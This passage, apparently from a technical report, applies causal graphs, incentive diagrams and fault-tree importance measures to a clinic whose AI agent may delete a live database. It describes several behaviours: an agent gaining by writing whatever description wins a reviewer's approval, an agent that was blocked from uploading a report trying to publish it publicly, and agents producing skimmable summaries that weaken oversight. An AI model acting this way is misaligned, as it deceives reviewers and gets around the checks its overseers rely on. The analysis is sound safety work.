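P(S or U) = 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.19

Multiplying these by the probability of N gives

P(H) = 0.007299 × 0.19 × 0.5 ≈ 0.00069

Patients therefore miss treatment in about 6.9 of every 10,000 tasks, and nearly 99% of those cases involve a wrong label. Ignoring the label and multiplying the overall probabilities of M (about 0.01) and G (0.107) would give only about 1 in 10,000, roughly a seventh of the correct figure.

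The probabilities in the table are enough to make the graph a Bayesian network. Jackson and colleagues see the ability to represent dependence between variables as a main advantage of these networks, since simpler cyber-risk models often treat variables as independent or only weakly related. They also warn that large networks are hard to compute and that experts struggle to supply well-calibrated probabilities. The number of probabilities doubles with each true-or-false parent, so a variable with five such parents needs 32. For H, a single logical formula determines all 32, so they don't have to be supplied separately.

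It is also hard to reuse values for M that were measured elsewhere. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, differences between the reconstructed situations explained 75% of the variation in how often harm occurred, and differences between the five models explained 2%. Another clinic's test of the same agent may therefore be a poor guide if that clinic's databases and instructions are different.

The equations make it possible to answer questions about single cases that the probabilities alone can't settle. Suppose the reviewer approved a deletion under a wrong label, and the clinic wants to know whether the same reviewer would have approved it under the right one. Three versions of the equations fit the table equally well but give different answers. If one noise number determines both decisions, as it does for M above, the probability is 0.1 ÷ 0.8, or 12.5%. If the two decisions have separate,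 independent noise, it is 10%. If the reviewer approves under a correct label only when they would have refused under a wrong one, it is zero.

### Seeing and doing

Past tasks on which the reviewer would have approved a deletion are more likely to have a wrong label. If the clinic used the rate of missed treatment on those tasks to estimate how much harm automatic approval would cause, its estimate would be wrong.

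| In a million tasks | Wrong label | Right label | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 10,000 | 990,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Reviewer would approve | 8,000 | 99,000 | 107,000 |
| Agent orders the deletion | 9,000 | 990 | 9,990 |
| Both | 7,200 | 99 | 7,299 |
| Patients miss treatment | 684 | 9 | 693 |

Of the 107,000 tasks on which the reviewer would approve, 693 end in missed treatment, so P(H | G = 1) is about 65 in 10,000. This is called "seeing" because the analyst selects the tasks on which G happens to be true.

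If the clinic forces approval on every task, all 9,990 orders go ahead. The backups and the staff both fail in 9.5% of those cases (0.19 × 0.5), which leads to missed treatment on about 949 tasks, so P(H | do(G = 1)) is only about 9.5 in 10,000. Forcing approval counts as "doing" because it removes the arrow from W to G and leaves the labels unchanged.

The entire gap comes from the label. A task with a wrong label and a willing reviewer ends in harm with probability 0.9 × 0.19 × 0.5 = 0.0855. With a right label, the probability is 0.000095. Both calculations average these two figures but give them different weights:

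P(H | G = 1) = 0.075 × 0.0855 + 0.925 × 0.000095 ≈ 0.0065

P(H | do(G = 1)) = 0.01 × 0.0855 + 0.99 × 0.000095 ≈ 0.00095

Among tasks the reviewer would approve, 7.5% have a wrong label, compared with 1% of all tasks. Forcing approval doesn't change the 1%. Automatic approval raises the overall figure of 6.9 by a little over a third, but comparing 65 with 6.9 would wrongly suggest that it makes harm about nine times as likely.

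Weighting by how common each label is among all tasks is an example of backdoor adjustment, a standard way to estimate an intervention's effect from records. The clinic can do this only if it recorded the label, or another variable that blocks the label's influence, along with approvals and missed treatments.

AI agents can make the same mistake when they learn from logs. Suppose the clinic's administrator always ran clean-ups on quiet nights. The logs would show that the booking system was fast after each clean-up, but this could be because the nights were quiet. An agent that ran a clean-up on a Monday morning might slow the system down. *CIVeX* (Rovai, 2026) proposes a check that runs before an agent changes anything. The check uses a causal graph to determine whether the action's effect can be estimated from past data. If it can, the check approves the action only when the estimated benefit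 is clear and the downside is acceptable. If a hidden common cause makes the effect impossible to estimate, the check recommends an experiment when the action has little downside and can be undone, and otherwise recommends no action.

In one of Rovai's examples, an agent considers adding an index to a database table to make searches faster. The number of searches and the number of updates affect both the decision to add an index and the resulting speed, so the check adjusts for both. It estimates a saving of 3.10 milliseconds, with a lower confidence bound of 2.85, and approves the action.

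On 1,890 synthetic cases, the check approved no harmful actions. In the hardest cases, it decided correctly 84.9% of the time, while Claude Sonnet, a language model that reasoned through the same evidence, wrongly approved 1.0%. Rovai designed the hard cases so that a hidden cause would make harmful actions look helpful, so they don't show how common this problem is in real logs. Someone must also supply the graph, and the check's guarantee holds only if that graph is correct.

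### The agent's choice as a decision

In the clinic's graph so far, M is much like a faulty disk, with a fixed probability of going wrong. But an agent may choose its action because of what the action will achieve. A causal influence diagram represents this by marking some variables as decisions and others as utilities, the quantities the agent is trying to increase. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) use such diagrams in *Agent Incentives* to predict which behaviour an objective will encourage. Arrows into a decision show what the agent can observe before choosing. The decision has no equation until the agent adopts a policy, a rule that turns observations into actions. The diagram then becomes an ordinary structural causal model.

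In the clinic's diagram, M is a decision, and the arrow from W to M means the agent sees the label. If the agent's score is the storage space it frees minus a penalty for time wasted on refused requests, that score is a utility with arrows from both M and G. H isn't a utility, because nobody scores the agent on whether patients receive treatment. The event chain from order to approval to missed treatment would look the same if the score counted missed treatment, so it doesn't show this difference in the agent's incentives.

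Everitt and colleagues define two incentives that an analyst can look for in the diagram. An instrumental control incentive exists on a variable X if the agent can affect its expected utility by using its decision to influence X. In symbols, for every optimal policy there is some alternative decision d for which

E[U(X_d) | observations] ≠ E[U | observations]

Here X_d is the value X would take under decision d, with the decision's other effects unchanged. They prove that a diagram allows this incentive if and only if it has a directed path from the decision through X to a utility.

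The clinic's diagram has no such path through G, because the agent's order doesn't change what the reviewer would decide. But if the agent also writes the description of the database that the reviewer reads, its decision includes how to ask as well as whether to ask, and a path runs from the decision through G to the score. The agent may then gain from whatever description wins approval, whether or not it is accurate. Everitt and colleagues find the same structure in a system that recommends posts and is rewarded for clicks. The system can gain by changing users' opinions so that their clicks are easier to predict. They propose rewarding it instead for the clicks predicted by a separate model of the user's original preferences.

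There is no path from H to the score, so the agent has no incentive to make patients miss treatment, but also none to prevent it.

*The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) explains why the path has to begin at the decision. An earlier definition of an incentive required only that the agent would benefit from controlling a variable. By that definition, a chess program always has an incentive to make its opponent resign immediately, even if the program has no way to do so.

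A response incentive exists on X if every optimal policy would make the agent's decision change under some intervention on X. The diagram allows this incentive if X can influence an observation that gives the agent useful information about its utility. In an example from Everitt and colleagues, a university predicts applicants' grades from their gender and high school. In their diagram, race influences which school a student attends, and the school influences grades. The most accurate predictor therefore responds to race, even though race is not an input, but need not respond to gender.

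In the clinic, the label is useful to the agent because it helps predict whether the reviewer will approve, so the agent may use it for reasons unrelated to patients. The earlier control-structure analysis suggested showing the agent the time of the latest booking. If that time affects neither the reviewer nor the score, an optimal agent has no reason to use it, so the clinic would also need to change the agent's objective.

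Real agents ignore relevant information, though not necessarily because of their incentives. Wang and colleagues examined 164 harmful sessions from two models. In 64 of them, the agent had already read something that revealed the danger but never named the danger in its own text before acting. The agents may have failed to recognise it.

According to *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026), researchers have used related models to study deception, manipulation and reward tampering, in which an AI system changes its own reward function. The results of Everitt and colleagues apply to one decision at a time and assume that the agent acts optimally. They can identify where an incentive might exist but not how strong it is, and they require a known causal structure. Everitt and colleagues point out that much of this structure often follows from how designers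 build the agent and its objective. This is less helpful for an agent based on a language model, because training may have given it goals that nobody wrote down.

### What past behaviour reveals about new settings

The clinic can measure how often its agent orders deletions under right and wrong labels. It may also want to know what the agent would do in a setting where nobody has tested it. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, prove how much an observer can infer about this from past behaviour. Their main results rest on four assumptions:

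- The agent behaves as if it had a world model, a structural causal model of its surroundings.
- It is "grounded", meaning that this model correctly predicts the effects of each possible decision in the setting where people have observed it.
- It chooses whatever its model predicts will give the highest expected utility.
- The observer can see that utility in the data.

Even under these favourable assumptions, two agents can have identical records and then make opposite choices. In Bellot and colleagues' example, a medical AI chooses between treatments A and B and tries to maximise recoveries. It is about to advise patients who also take a second drug, which fixes their blood pressure at a level that only 40% of the original patients had naturally. In one world model that fits all the data, B would cure 80% of these patients and A 20%. In another that fits equally well, B would cure 40% and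 A 80%. An observer can't tell which model the AI has, so can't predict its choice.

The data show how the treatments work at this blood pressure only for the 40% of patients who had it anyway, so they leave open which treatment works better at that level. Of all patients, 40% have this blood pressure and recover under B, compared with 20% under A, which puts B ahead by 20 percentage points. Nobody has observed how the other 60% would respond if their blood pressure were changed to this level, and they could shift the comparison by up to 60 points in either direction. The AI could therefore believe that B is anywhere from 40 points worse to 80 points better than A.

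Under the general formula, if the agent's decisions don't affect the condition that is about to change, and people have observed the agent in only one setting, an observer can't rule out any choice unless the new condition already held in more than half of the observed cases. Suppose the clinic's storage was nearly full on one task in ten, and the clinic now cuts the storage so that it is always nearly full. If the agent knows about the change and takes it into account, no record of past behaviour, however good, can rule out that it will order the deletion of the live database. The deletion may still be unlikely, but the clinic needs evidence other than the record to rule it out.

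If the agent knows that something has changed but the observer has no information about how, the observer can't rule out any decision. Some knowledge of the new setting helps but may not be enough. When Bellot and colleagues supposed that 90% of a new group of patients had the blood pressure in question, they still couldn't exclude either treatment. Observing the agent in several settings narrows the range of possible world models, so the clinic has a reason to run trials with full storage before making the change.

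Past behaviour also reveals little about an agent's view of harm. A grounded agent could believe that Treatment 2 from the earlier example harms 0% of patients, 20%, or any share in between, and its choices might not show which of these it believes.

The assumption of a world model has some theoretical support. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes a theorem by Richens and Everitt about agents that perform nearly as well as possible after every local change to their environment. Such an agent's behaviour is enough to reconstruct an approximate causal model of everything relevant to its utility. But the clinic has no evidence that its agent adapts this well, so the theorem may not apply.

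Relaxing the other assumptions makes prediction harder. In the medical example, the lowest possible advantage of B falls from −40 points to −55 if the AI's beliefs can differ slightly from the data. It falls to −64 if the AI pursues its own idea of health, which agrees with the recorded one at least 90% of the time when the record shows a healthy patient. If nobody knows how the AI's real goal relates to the recorded one, the lowest possible advantage is −100 and the data provide no information. Knowing the causal structure, however, can narrow the range.

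For settings like those it has tested, the clinic can keep its measured values of 0.9 and 0.001 in the equation for M. For a new setting that the agent takes into account, it may have to assume that both values could be anywhere from 0 to 1. If the other values in the graph stay the same, they still limit the probability of harm. Even if the agent ordered the deletion on every task, patients would miss treatment with probability 0.107 × 0.19 × 0.5, or about 102 in 10,000. This limit holds only if the agent can't influence the other variables. If the agent could always persuade the reviewer to approve, the limit would rise to 950 in 10,000.

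## Modelling feedback, adaptation and several agents

The clinic's causal graph describes one task at a time. In it, the reviewer is as likely to approve a bad deletion on the first day as on the thousandth, but someone who approves requests all day may grow less careful. Attackers and other AI agents also react to what has already happened. An effect can then influence its own cause, which a graph without loops can't show directly.

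### Why the graph can't contain a loop

An analyst calculates a Bayesian network by starting with the variables that have no causes and following the arrows. If a careful reviewer finds mistakes, and finding mistakes keeps the reviewer careful, the arrows run in both directions and the analyst can't calculate either variable first. Writing equations doesn't solve this. If "careful" equals "finds mistakes" and "finds mistakes" equals "careful", both could be true or both could be false, and the equations don't determine which.

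Adding time to the model removes the cycle. This week's attention affects this week's approvals, which affect next week's attention, so no arrow leads back to an earlier week.

### Ways to represent feedback

In a time-indexed graph, the analyst copies each variable for each time step. With attention added, the clinic has eight variables, so ten weeks need 80 copies. The same equations can serve every week, except that any variable whose value carries over from one week to the next needs a new equation. A wrong label, for example, usually stays wrong until someone corrects it. If the analyst samples W independently each week, the model will spread the risk over the year, although it is actually concentrated in the weeks before the correction.

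A causal loop diagram shows the feedback loop directly but can't be used to calculate its effects. An arrow gets a plus sign if cause and effect move in the same direction and a minus sign if they move in opposite directions. A loop with an even number of minus signs is reinforcing, which means it amplifies a change. For example, if the reviewer's attention falls, approvals speed up, the manager sends more requests, and attention falls further. A loop with an odd number is balancing, which means it counteracts a change, as when careless approvals cause a near miss that makes the reviewer careful again. The clinic could draw both loops in an afternoon, but the drawing wouldn't show which is stronger.

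System dynamics makes a causal model quantitative. It treats attention as a "stock", a quantity that builds up or drains away, and the weekly loss of attention as a "flow". Every flow needs an equation, and a model can produce plausible curves before anyone has tested it. *The Mechanics of Democratic Dominance* (2026), for instance, models political support, compares the results with a synthetic pattern, and leaves tests against real elections to future work.

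In agent-based simulation, the analyst gives each person or AI agent its own rules and simulates them together many times. This would suit a clinic where several reviewers copy one another's habits. But the analyst has to invent rules for everyone involved, and may struggle to work out which rule produced a result.

The last option is to keep using a static graph, but replace it often, which avoids new equations. However, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) warn in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* that maintaining a Bayesian network takes dedicated effort, and that both its structure and its numbers need regular review.

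### A reviewer who gets tired

Suppose the clinic's reviewers tire of approval requests and lose 5% of their remaining attention each week. Let g be the chance that they wrongly approve the deletion of a correctly labelled live database. It starts at 0.10, as in the clinic's table, and after t weeks

1 − g = 0.9 × 0.95^t

After ten weeks, 0.95^10 is about 0.60, so 1 − g is about 0.54 and g is about 0.46.

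This is a balancing loop because the weekly loss shrinks as less attention remains. The calculation assumes a steady flow of requests. If the manager doubled the requests after week five and the weekly loss doubled to 10%, g would reach 0.59 by week ten.

| Week | g | Missed treatment per million tasks, right label | Wrong label | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 9 | 684 | 693 |
| 10 | 0.46 | 43 | 684 | 727 |
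| 52 | 0.94 | 88 | 684 | 772 |

A snapshot model from week 0 would miss a more than fourfold rise in harm from correctly labelled databases. Its estimate of total harm would still be nearly right at week 10, because most of the harm involves wrong labels, and the reviewer approves 80% of bad deletions in those cases from the start. If tiredness affects those decisions in the same way, the approval rate rises to 88% and total harm reaches 796.

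The error matters more once the clinic corrects all its labels. The snapshot predicts that about 10 tasks per million will then end in missed treatment, but ten weeks later about 44 do. Correcting the labels is still clearly worthwhile, but relying on the reviewer for the remaining risk would be a mistake.

### Evidence of approval fatigue

The largest measurement comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The study had 1,053 paid testers use the company's coding agent, and replaced the text of one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Testers blocked about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. In the clinic's terms, g would start at 0.83 and rise to 0.95, so a starting value of 0.10 looks very optimistic. The clinic's formula would take about 24 weeks to produce the same proportional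 loss of attention.

Anthropic published these results to support an automated check that replaces most prompts. The testers weren't working on their own projects, and the study covers single sessions, not weeks. Testers who reached 50 prompts may have been less careful to begin with.

Hospitals and clinics have longer records. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, studied computer reminders sent to 112 primary care clinicians over three and a half years. Each additional reminder per visit lowered the likelihood of acceptance by 30%, but acceptance of six newly introduced reminders didn't decline over time. This suggests that clinicians accept fewer reminders because they are overloaded, not because they gradually tire of them. If the clinic's reviewer works the same way, the reviewer's attention depends on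 how many requests arrive at once and may recover when there are fewer, so a formula that calculates attention from the number of weeks would be wrong.

Another study that Ancker and colleagues cite did find that responses to alerts about recruiting patients for clinical trials fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. That is a loss of about 1% a week, although they quote 2.7%. At 1% a week, g would be only 0.19 after ten weeks.

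People may also stop reviewing altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) finds that user review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports it examined, and in 80 of them users had switched on automatic approval. G then jumps to 1, and a model of smooth decline cannot represent that jump.

Sending fewer requests is an obvious remedy. In a simulation in Turan's *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), sending every action to a tiring reviewer was less safe than sending only some. But that result follows from the fatigue curve Turan assumed, which nobody has fitted to real reviewers. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) gives a reason for caution, because users who wrote standing rules for their agent saw fewer prompts about actions that went beyond their request but approved more of those actions. Users had approved 133 of the 148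 such actions that went ahead.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes a possible second loop through training. If developers treat approvals as a sign of success, an agent may learn to write confident, easily skimmed summaries, which make reviewers even less careful. The paper recommends giving reviewers breaks, rotating them and planting errors. The clinic already uses planted requests as evidence for G, and it could repeat them. With 20 planted deletions of correctly labelled databases, it would expect about two wrong approvals at the start and nine after ten weeks.

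Mitchell and colleagues respond to the common objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to follow as they happen. Reports of an Anthropic usage study don't settle whether people will adapt. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users approve fewer individual steps but interrupt more often. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that experienced users don't intervene much more often.

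### Attackers and defenders who adapt

Suppose someone wants to destroy the clinic's bookings. They can change the label, with a 30% chance of success, or trick an administrator into giving the agent the wrong database name, with a 20% chance. They choose to change the label. The clinic then adds a label check that cuts that method's chance of success to 5%. If the analyst's model assumes the attacker will keep using the same method, the analyst will estimate the new risk at 5%. But the attacker switches to tricking the administrator, so the actual risk is 20%.

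To represent this, the analyst makes the attacker's method a decision and draws an arrow to it from the label check, because the attacker can find out about the check. The analyst then has to estimate what attackers know and want. Attackers might also target the reviewer's attention. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes work in which Google DeepMind anticipates attacks designed to tire reviewers out.

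Defenders also respond. If an attacker makes 100 independent attempts, each with a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 63%. If staff have a 10% chance of noticing each failed attempt and then shut the attacker out for good, the chance falls to about 9%. Attackers who learn from their failures raise that chance again, so a static model could overestimate or underestimate the risk. Jackson and colleagues observe that most current risk models show one likely attack against an assumed set of defences, although a real attack may last for weeks while both sides adjust.

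As the clinic's event tree showed, an AI agent can also try another method when its first is blocked. Anthropic describes a case at the company in which an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive, then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. An automated check stopped it. The clinic's graph may therefore need a variable for what the agent tries after being blocked.

### Agents that share a weakness

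Suppose the clinic adds a second AI agent that must confirm every deletion. It makes mistakes at the same rates as the first, 0.9 with a wrong label and 0.001 with a right one, so each agent is wrong on about 1% of tasks. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on about 1 task in 10,000. But both read the same label, so the probability is

0.01 × 0.9² + 0.99 × 0.001² ≈ 0.0081

or 81 in 10,000. If the two agents always respond identically, it is about 100 in 10,000 and the second agent adds no protection.

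The remedy depends on what the agents share.

| Shared part | How both agents go wrong | Arrows in the graph | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | They misread the same evidence in the same way | From the model to both decisions | Use a different model for the second agent |
| Tool | A faulty report shows that nobody uses the database | From the report to both decisions | Give the second agent another source |
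| Message channel | The first agent tells the second that this is a test database | From the first decision to the second | Have the second agent decide before it reads the message |

A different model may help less than the clinic hopes, because the choice of model explained very little of the variation in harm in Wang and colleagues' experiments. Two different models that see the same wrong label could easily make the same mistake.

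With many agents, these links can form loops. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* cites the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, when one large sell order and further selling by high-speed trading algorithms helped erase almost $1 trillion in US market value. Prices recovered within half an hour. Each algorithm's sales could lower the prices the others reacted to, so testing one algorithm alone wouldn't have revealed the danger.

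### Gradual loss of human control

Some researchers worry that people could lose control of society without any sudden takeover by AI. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) summarises a scenario by Kulveit and colleagues in which human influence over the economy, culture and politics slowly declines as AI systems outperform human experts. The scenario has no single event to put in the middle of a bow-tie diagram, but parts of it can still become variables in a causal model.

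| Step | What someone could measure | What remains narrative |
|---|---|---|
| AI replaces human labour | Share of national income paid as wages | People become economically irrelevant |
| AI takes over business decisions | Share of large purchases that no person reviews | Companies stop serving human interests |
| AI-made content fills the culture | Share of reading and viewing time spent on it | It changes what people value |
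| AI runs much of the state | Share of official decisions that a citizen can appeal to a person | The state stops answering to its citizens |
| The process can't be reversed | Whether an office can work for a week without its AI systems | Society as a whole could not take back control |

The entries in the middle column are easier to define than to link to their effects. For example, statisticians already measure the wage share, but nobody has an equation for how a fall in it changes a government's behaviour. The last row is the hardest because it concerns what would happen if people tried to regain control. One office could run a trial like the clinic's timed exercise without its database, but the results would reveal little about a whole country.

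Jedlička objects that this scenario and a similar one by Kasirzadeh contain only reinforcing loops. They leave out resistance, conflict and other reactions that could slow the process or reverse it. A small equation shows how much this matters. Let x be the share of important decisions that AI systems make, and suppose that each year it changes by

r × x × (1 − x) − b × x

where r is the strength of the reinforcing loop and b is the strength of resistance. If r = 0.2 and b = 0, x rises towards 1. If b = 0.1, it settles at one half, because the two terms cancel when x = 1 − b/r. If b is at least as large as r, x falls towards zero. The outcome depends on the ratio of two numbers that nobody knows how to measure.

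Jedlička's historical examples show that societies resist technology, but not that this resistance will be strong enough. Conflict does not always have a balancing effect either, because his own example of weapons research includes a reinforcing loop in which the success of the atomic bomb led to more military spending on science. He also argues that people react to predictions about AI, so a widely believed forecast could change the outcome it describes.

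Researchers have had more success modelling single steps. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) models how quickly a user stops second-guessing an AI adviser. The adviser's answers affect that rate, so later use will change what a safety check at launch measures.

### When the extra detail is worth it

Modelling these dynamics is useful because a static graph can be right when someone draws it and badly wrong a few months later. However, every loop requires more numbers. The clinic's snapshot uses eight probabilities. Adding rates for the loss of attention, its recovery, the effect of extra requests, the correction of labels and the decay of backups makes 13. Jackson and colleagues point out that the number of possible correlations grows even faster. Eight parameters form 28 pairs, and 13 form 78. Modelling those correlations can introduce further numbers that are just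 as uncertain.

Small errors also build up over time. After a year, g is 0.47 if the reviewer loses 1% of their attention each week and 0.94 if they lose 5%. The evidence on alerts doesn't show which rate is closer to the true one.

The extra detail is most useful when it could change a decision. The clinic doesn't need it to choose between correcting labels and giving the reviewer more rest, because correcting labels prevents far more harm in both the static and the changing model. But even a rough model of the feedback loop helps the clinic decide how often to test the reviewer. To keep g from rising by more than 0.1 between tests, the clinic should at first test every two weeks if the weekly loss is 5%, or about every eleven weeks if it is 1%.

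## Finding the intermediate variables that matter most

The clinic can't improve, test and monitor every variable in its graph, so it has to decide which ones are critical. "Critical" can mean that changing the variable would prevent the most harm, that every pathway passes through it, or that it gives early warning. A variable can be critical in one sense but not another. For example, patients miss treatment only if the reviewer would approve the deletion, but adding a second reviewer may barely reduce the harm.

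### Which change prevents the most harm

The standard measure, which Z. W. Birnbaum proposed in 1969, is the probability of harm if an event is certain minus the probability if it is impossible. For an event X in the clinic's graph,

B(X) = P(H | do(X = 1)) − P(H | do(X = 0))

The table applies this to the clinic's probabilities. All figures are cases of missed treatment per 10,000 tasks, and the current figure is 6.9.

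| Event | If certain | If impossible | Birnbaum importance | Improvement potential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W: wrong label | 684 | 0.1 | 684 | 6.8 |
| M: agent orders the deletion | 102 | 0 | 102 | 6.9 |
| S: backups on the same volume | 36.5 | 3.6 | 32.8 | 3.3 |
| U: backups will not restore | 36.5 | 3.6 | 32.8 | 3.3 |
| N: staff cannot rebuild in time | 13.9 | 0 | 13.9 | 6.9 |
| G: reviewer would approve | 9.5 | 0 | 9.5 | 6.9 |

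Rausand, in *Component Importance*, gives two other ways to read Birnbaum's number when the events are independent. It is the rate at which the probability of harm changes as the event becomes more likely, and also the probability that the other events are in a state where this one decides the outcome. S decides the outcome when M, G and N are true and U is false, which has a probability of 0.007299 × 0.5 × 0.9, or about 33 in 10,000.

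The measure ignores how likely the event is, which Haugen and Rausand, in *Importance of Basic Events*, mention as a possible weakness. If only one label in a million were wrong, W would still score 684. Improvement potential, in the last column of the table, avoids this problem. It is the current probability of harm minus the probability if the event were impossible, so it shows how much harm the clinic could prevent at best.

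M, G and N tie at 6.9 because the harm requires all three. But staff won't always rebuild the bookings in time, and an agent with no power to delete can't do the clean-ups. Rausand therefore also defines a "credible" improvement potential, which uses the best level someone could realistically achieve. A label check that found nine out of ten wrong labels would prevent about 6.2 cases per 10,000 tasks, while a practised procedure that halved N would prevent about 3.5.

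Some variables need protection more than improvement. Vesely, Davis and colleagues (1983), in *Measures of Risk Importance and Their Applications*, defined two measures for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission to separate these cases. Risk reduction worth ranks possible improvements, and risk achievement worth ranks what to keep reliable. Analysts usually calculate them as ratios:

Risk reduction worth = P(H) ÷ P(H | do(X = 0))

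Risk achievement worth = P(H | do(X = 1)) ÷ P(H)

Harm would rise 99-fold if every label became wrong, but only 1.4-fold if the reviewer approved everything, because the reviewer already approves most of the deletions that lead to harm. The clinic therefore has more reason to guard against a software update that scrambles its labels than against a careless reviewer.

These calculations use interventions because some of the clinic's events share a cause. *BDDs Strike Back* (2022), a paper on fast calculations for fault trees, instead defines Birnbaum's measure with ordinary conditional probabilities. The two versions give the same result when events are independent, but in the clinic's graph the conditional version also includes the label's influence, as in the earlier comparison of seeing and doing. This gives M a value of 694 instead of 102, which puts it ahead of W.

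### Comparing the clinic's safeguards

Suppose the clinic can adopt only one safeguard. It could correct its labels, move its backups to a separate volume, practise rebuilding the bookings, or add a second reviewer. The second reviewer would see the same approval screen as the first. The two would decide independently when the label is right, but a wrong label would mislead both in the same way, so they would always decide alike.

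With a wrong label, both reviewers approve with probability 0.8, the same as one reviewer. With a right label, the probability falls from 0.1 to 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. The probability of harm is then

(0.01 × 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.99 × 0.001 × 0.01) × 0.19 × 0.5 ≈ 0.000685

The next table compares this with the other safeguards, and with the results an analyst would get by treating the fault tree's events as independent.

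| Safeguard | Cases per 10,000 tasks, causal graph | Cases per 10,000 tasks, fault tree |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.9 | 1.0 |
| Correct labels | 0.1 | W is not in the tree |
| Rebuilding practice that halves N | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| Backups on a separate volume | 3.6 | 0.5 |
| Second reviewer who reads the same label | 6.85 | 0.1 |

An analyst who used only the fault tree would choose the second reviewer. As before, leaving out the label makes M and G look independent. Adding a second reviewer would then put another event with probability 0.107 under the same AND gate, reducing the estimated harm by 89%. In the causal graph, harm falls by about 1%, because nearly all harm involves a wrong label, and the second reviewer makes no difference in those cases.

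Rausand warns that the usual definition of Birnbaum's measure, as a rate of change, doesn't work when failures have a common cause. Fault-tree software can handle common causes if someone specifies them. *The xSAP Safety Analysis Platform* (2015) describes a tool that lets an analyst make one event trigger several faults, as when debris from an engine burst hits several parts of an aircraft. The tool treats all other faults as independent, so if the analyst doesn't specify that both reviewers read the same label, it will overestimate the second reviewer's value too.

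Each improvement can change which one is best to make next, so the clinic should recalculate the table after each change instead of working down the original ranking. Once it has corrected the labels, a second reviewer would cut the remaining harm from about 0.1 case per 10,000 tasks to 0.01, while a separate volume would only halve it. Both absolute gains are tiny, so the clinic may decide to stop after correcting the labels.

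Interventions can also prevent more harm together than the sum of their separate effects. Moving the backups alone prevents 3.3 cases, as does making sure that they restore. Doing both prevents all 6.9 because the harm requires at least one of the faults they fix. The drop to zero cases applies only to the clinic's model, which leaves out other ways for backups to fail.

### Which variables every pathway passes through

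Fussell-Vesely importance measures how much of the harm involves a particular event. *A Hybrid Real-Time Framework for Efficient Fussell-Vesely Importance Evaluation* (2024) calls it the most commonly used importance measure for fault trees. Haugen and Rausand define it as

FV(X) = P(at least one minimal cut set containing X has occurred | H)

The clinic's minimal cut sets are {M, G, S, N} and {M, G, U, N}. M, G and N are in both, so each scores 1. S and U each score 0.1 ÷ 0.19, or about 0.53. Their scores add up to slightly more than 1 because both faults are sometimes present at once.

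W has no score because it isn't in either cut set, although nearly 99% of the harm involves a wrong label. An analyst who ranked events only by this measure would therefore overlook the clinic's best safeguard. The measure also doesn't distinguish between M, G and N, although they differ greatly in how easily the clinic can change them.

A causal graph offers another way to look for variables that every pathway shares. A blocking set is a set of variables that intercepts every directed path from one variable to another. Two paths run from the label to the harm, one through M and one through G, so {M, G} is a blocking set. Fixing both variables stops the label from affecting patients, but if someone fixes only M, by making the agent order the deletion every time, the label still affects patients through the reviewer.

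The equations sometimes allow a smaller set. Since the harm requires M, fixing M at "false" prevents it whatever the reviewer does. To find every such set, the analyst picks at least one event from each minimal cut set and drops any that aren't needed. For the clinic this gives {M}, {G}, {N} and {S, U}. The backups count as one barrier only if the clinic fixes both S and U.

These sets depend on which pathways the model includes. If the clinic adds disk failure, M and G no longer block every pathway, but {N} and {S, U} still do. They would also block pathways from unlisted causes of a lost database, provided the same backups and staff could repair the damage. This is a reason to invest in barriers close to the harm when the list of causes is probably incomplete. But these barriers work only after the database is lost, so the clinic still has to close its booking system for a while.

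### How the label's effect reaches patients

Mediation analysis divides a cause's effect among the variables that transmit it. In the clinic, a wrong label harms patients only by misleading the agent and the reviewer. To separate these two effects, the analyst changes the label for one of them and keeps it the same for the other. The resulting change in harm is called a path-specific effect because the label changes along only one path.

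| Agent acts as if the label is | Reviewer judges as if the label is | Cases per 10,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 0.1 |
| Right | Wrong | 0.8 |
| Wrong | Right | 85.5 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 684 |

Let H(m, g) be the outcome when the agent acts on label m and the reviewer on label g, with 1 for wrong and 0 for right. The effect through the agent alone is

P(H(1, 0)) − P(H(0, 0)) = 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.095 − 0.001 × 0.1 × 0.095 ≈ 0.0085

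or about 85 cases per 10,000 tasks. The effect through the reviewer alone is only 0.7. The remaining 598 cases, 87% of the label's total effect, occur only when the label misleads both. Nobody can assign those cases to just one of them, so it would be a mistake to ask what percentage of the harm is the reviewer's fault.

The calculation does suggest another safeguard, which is to remove the label from the approval screen and show a sample of the records instead. If the reviewer then judged every request as well as they now judge correctly labelled ones, harm would fall from 6.9 to about 0.95 cases per 10,000 tasks. This would prevent much more harm than adding a second reviewer who also sees the label. The clinic would have to test whether reviewers are that accurate without the label, because they might still mistake real bookings for test data.

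### Which variables give early warning

A variable can give early warning of harm without causing it. If a database labelled "test" keeps receiving new bookings, the label is probably wrong. Switching off the alert that reports these bookings wouldn't correct the label. The right measure for a warning is therefore the ordinary conditional probability P(H | signal), compared with P(H).

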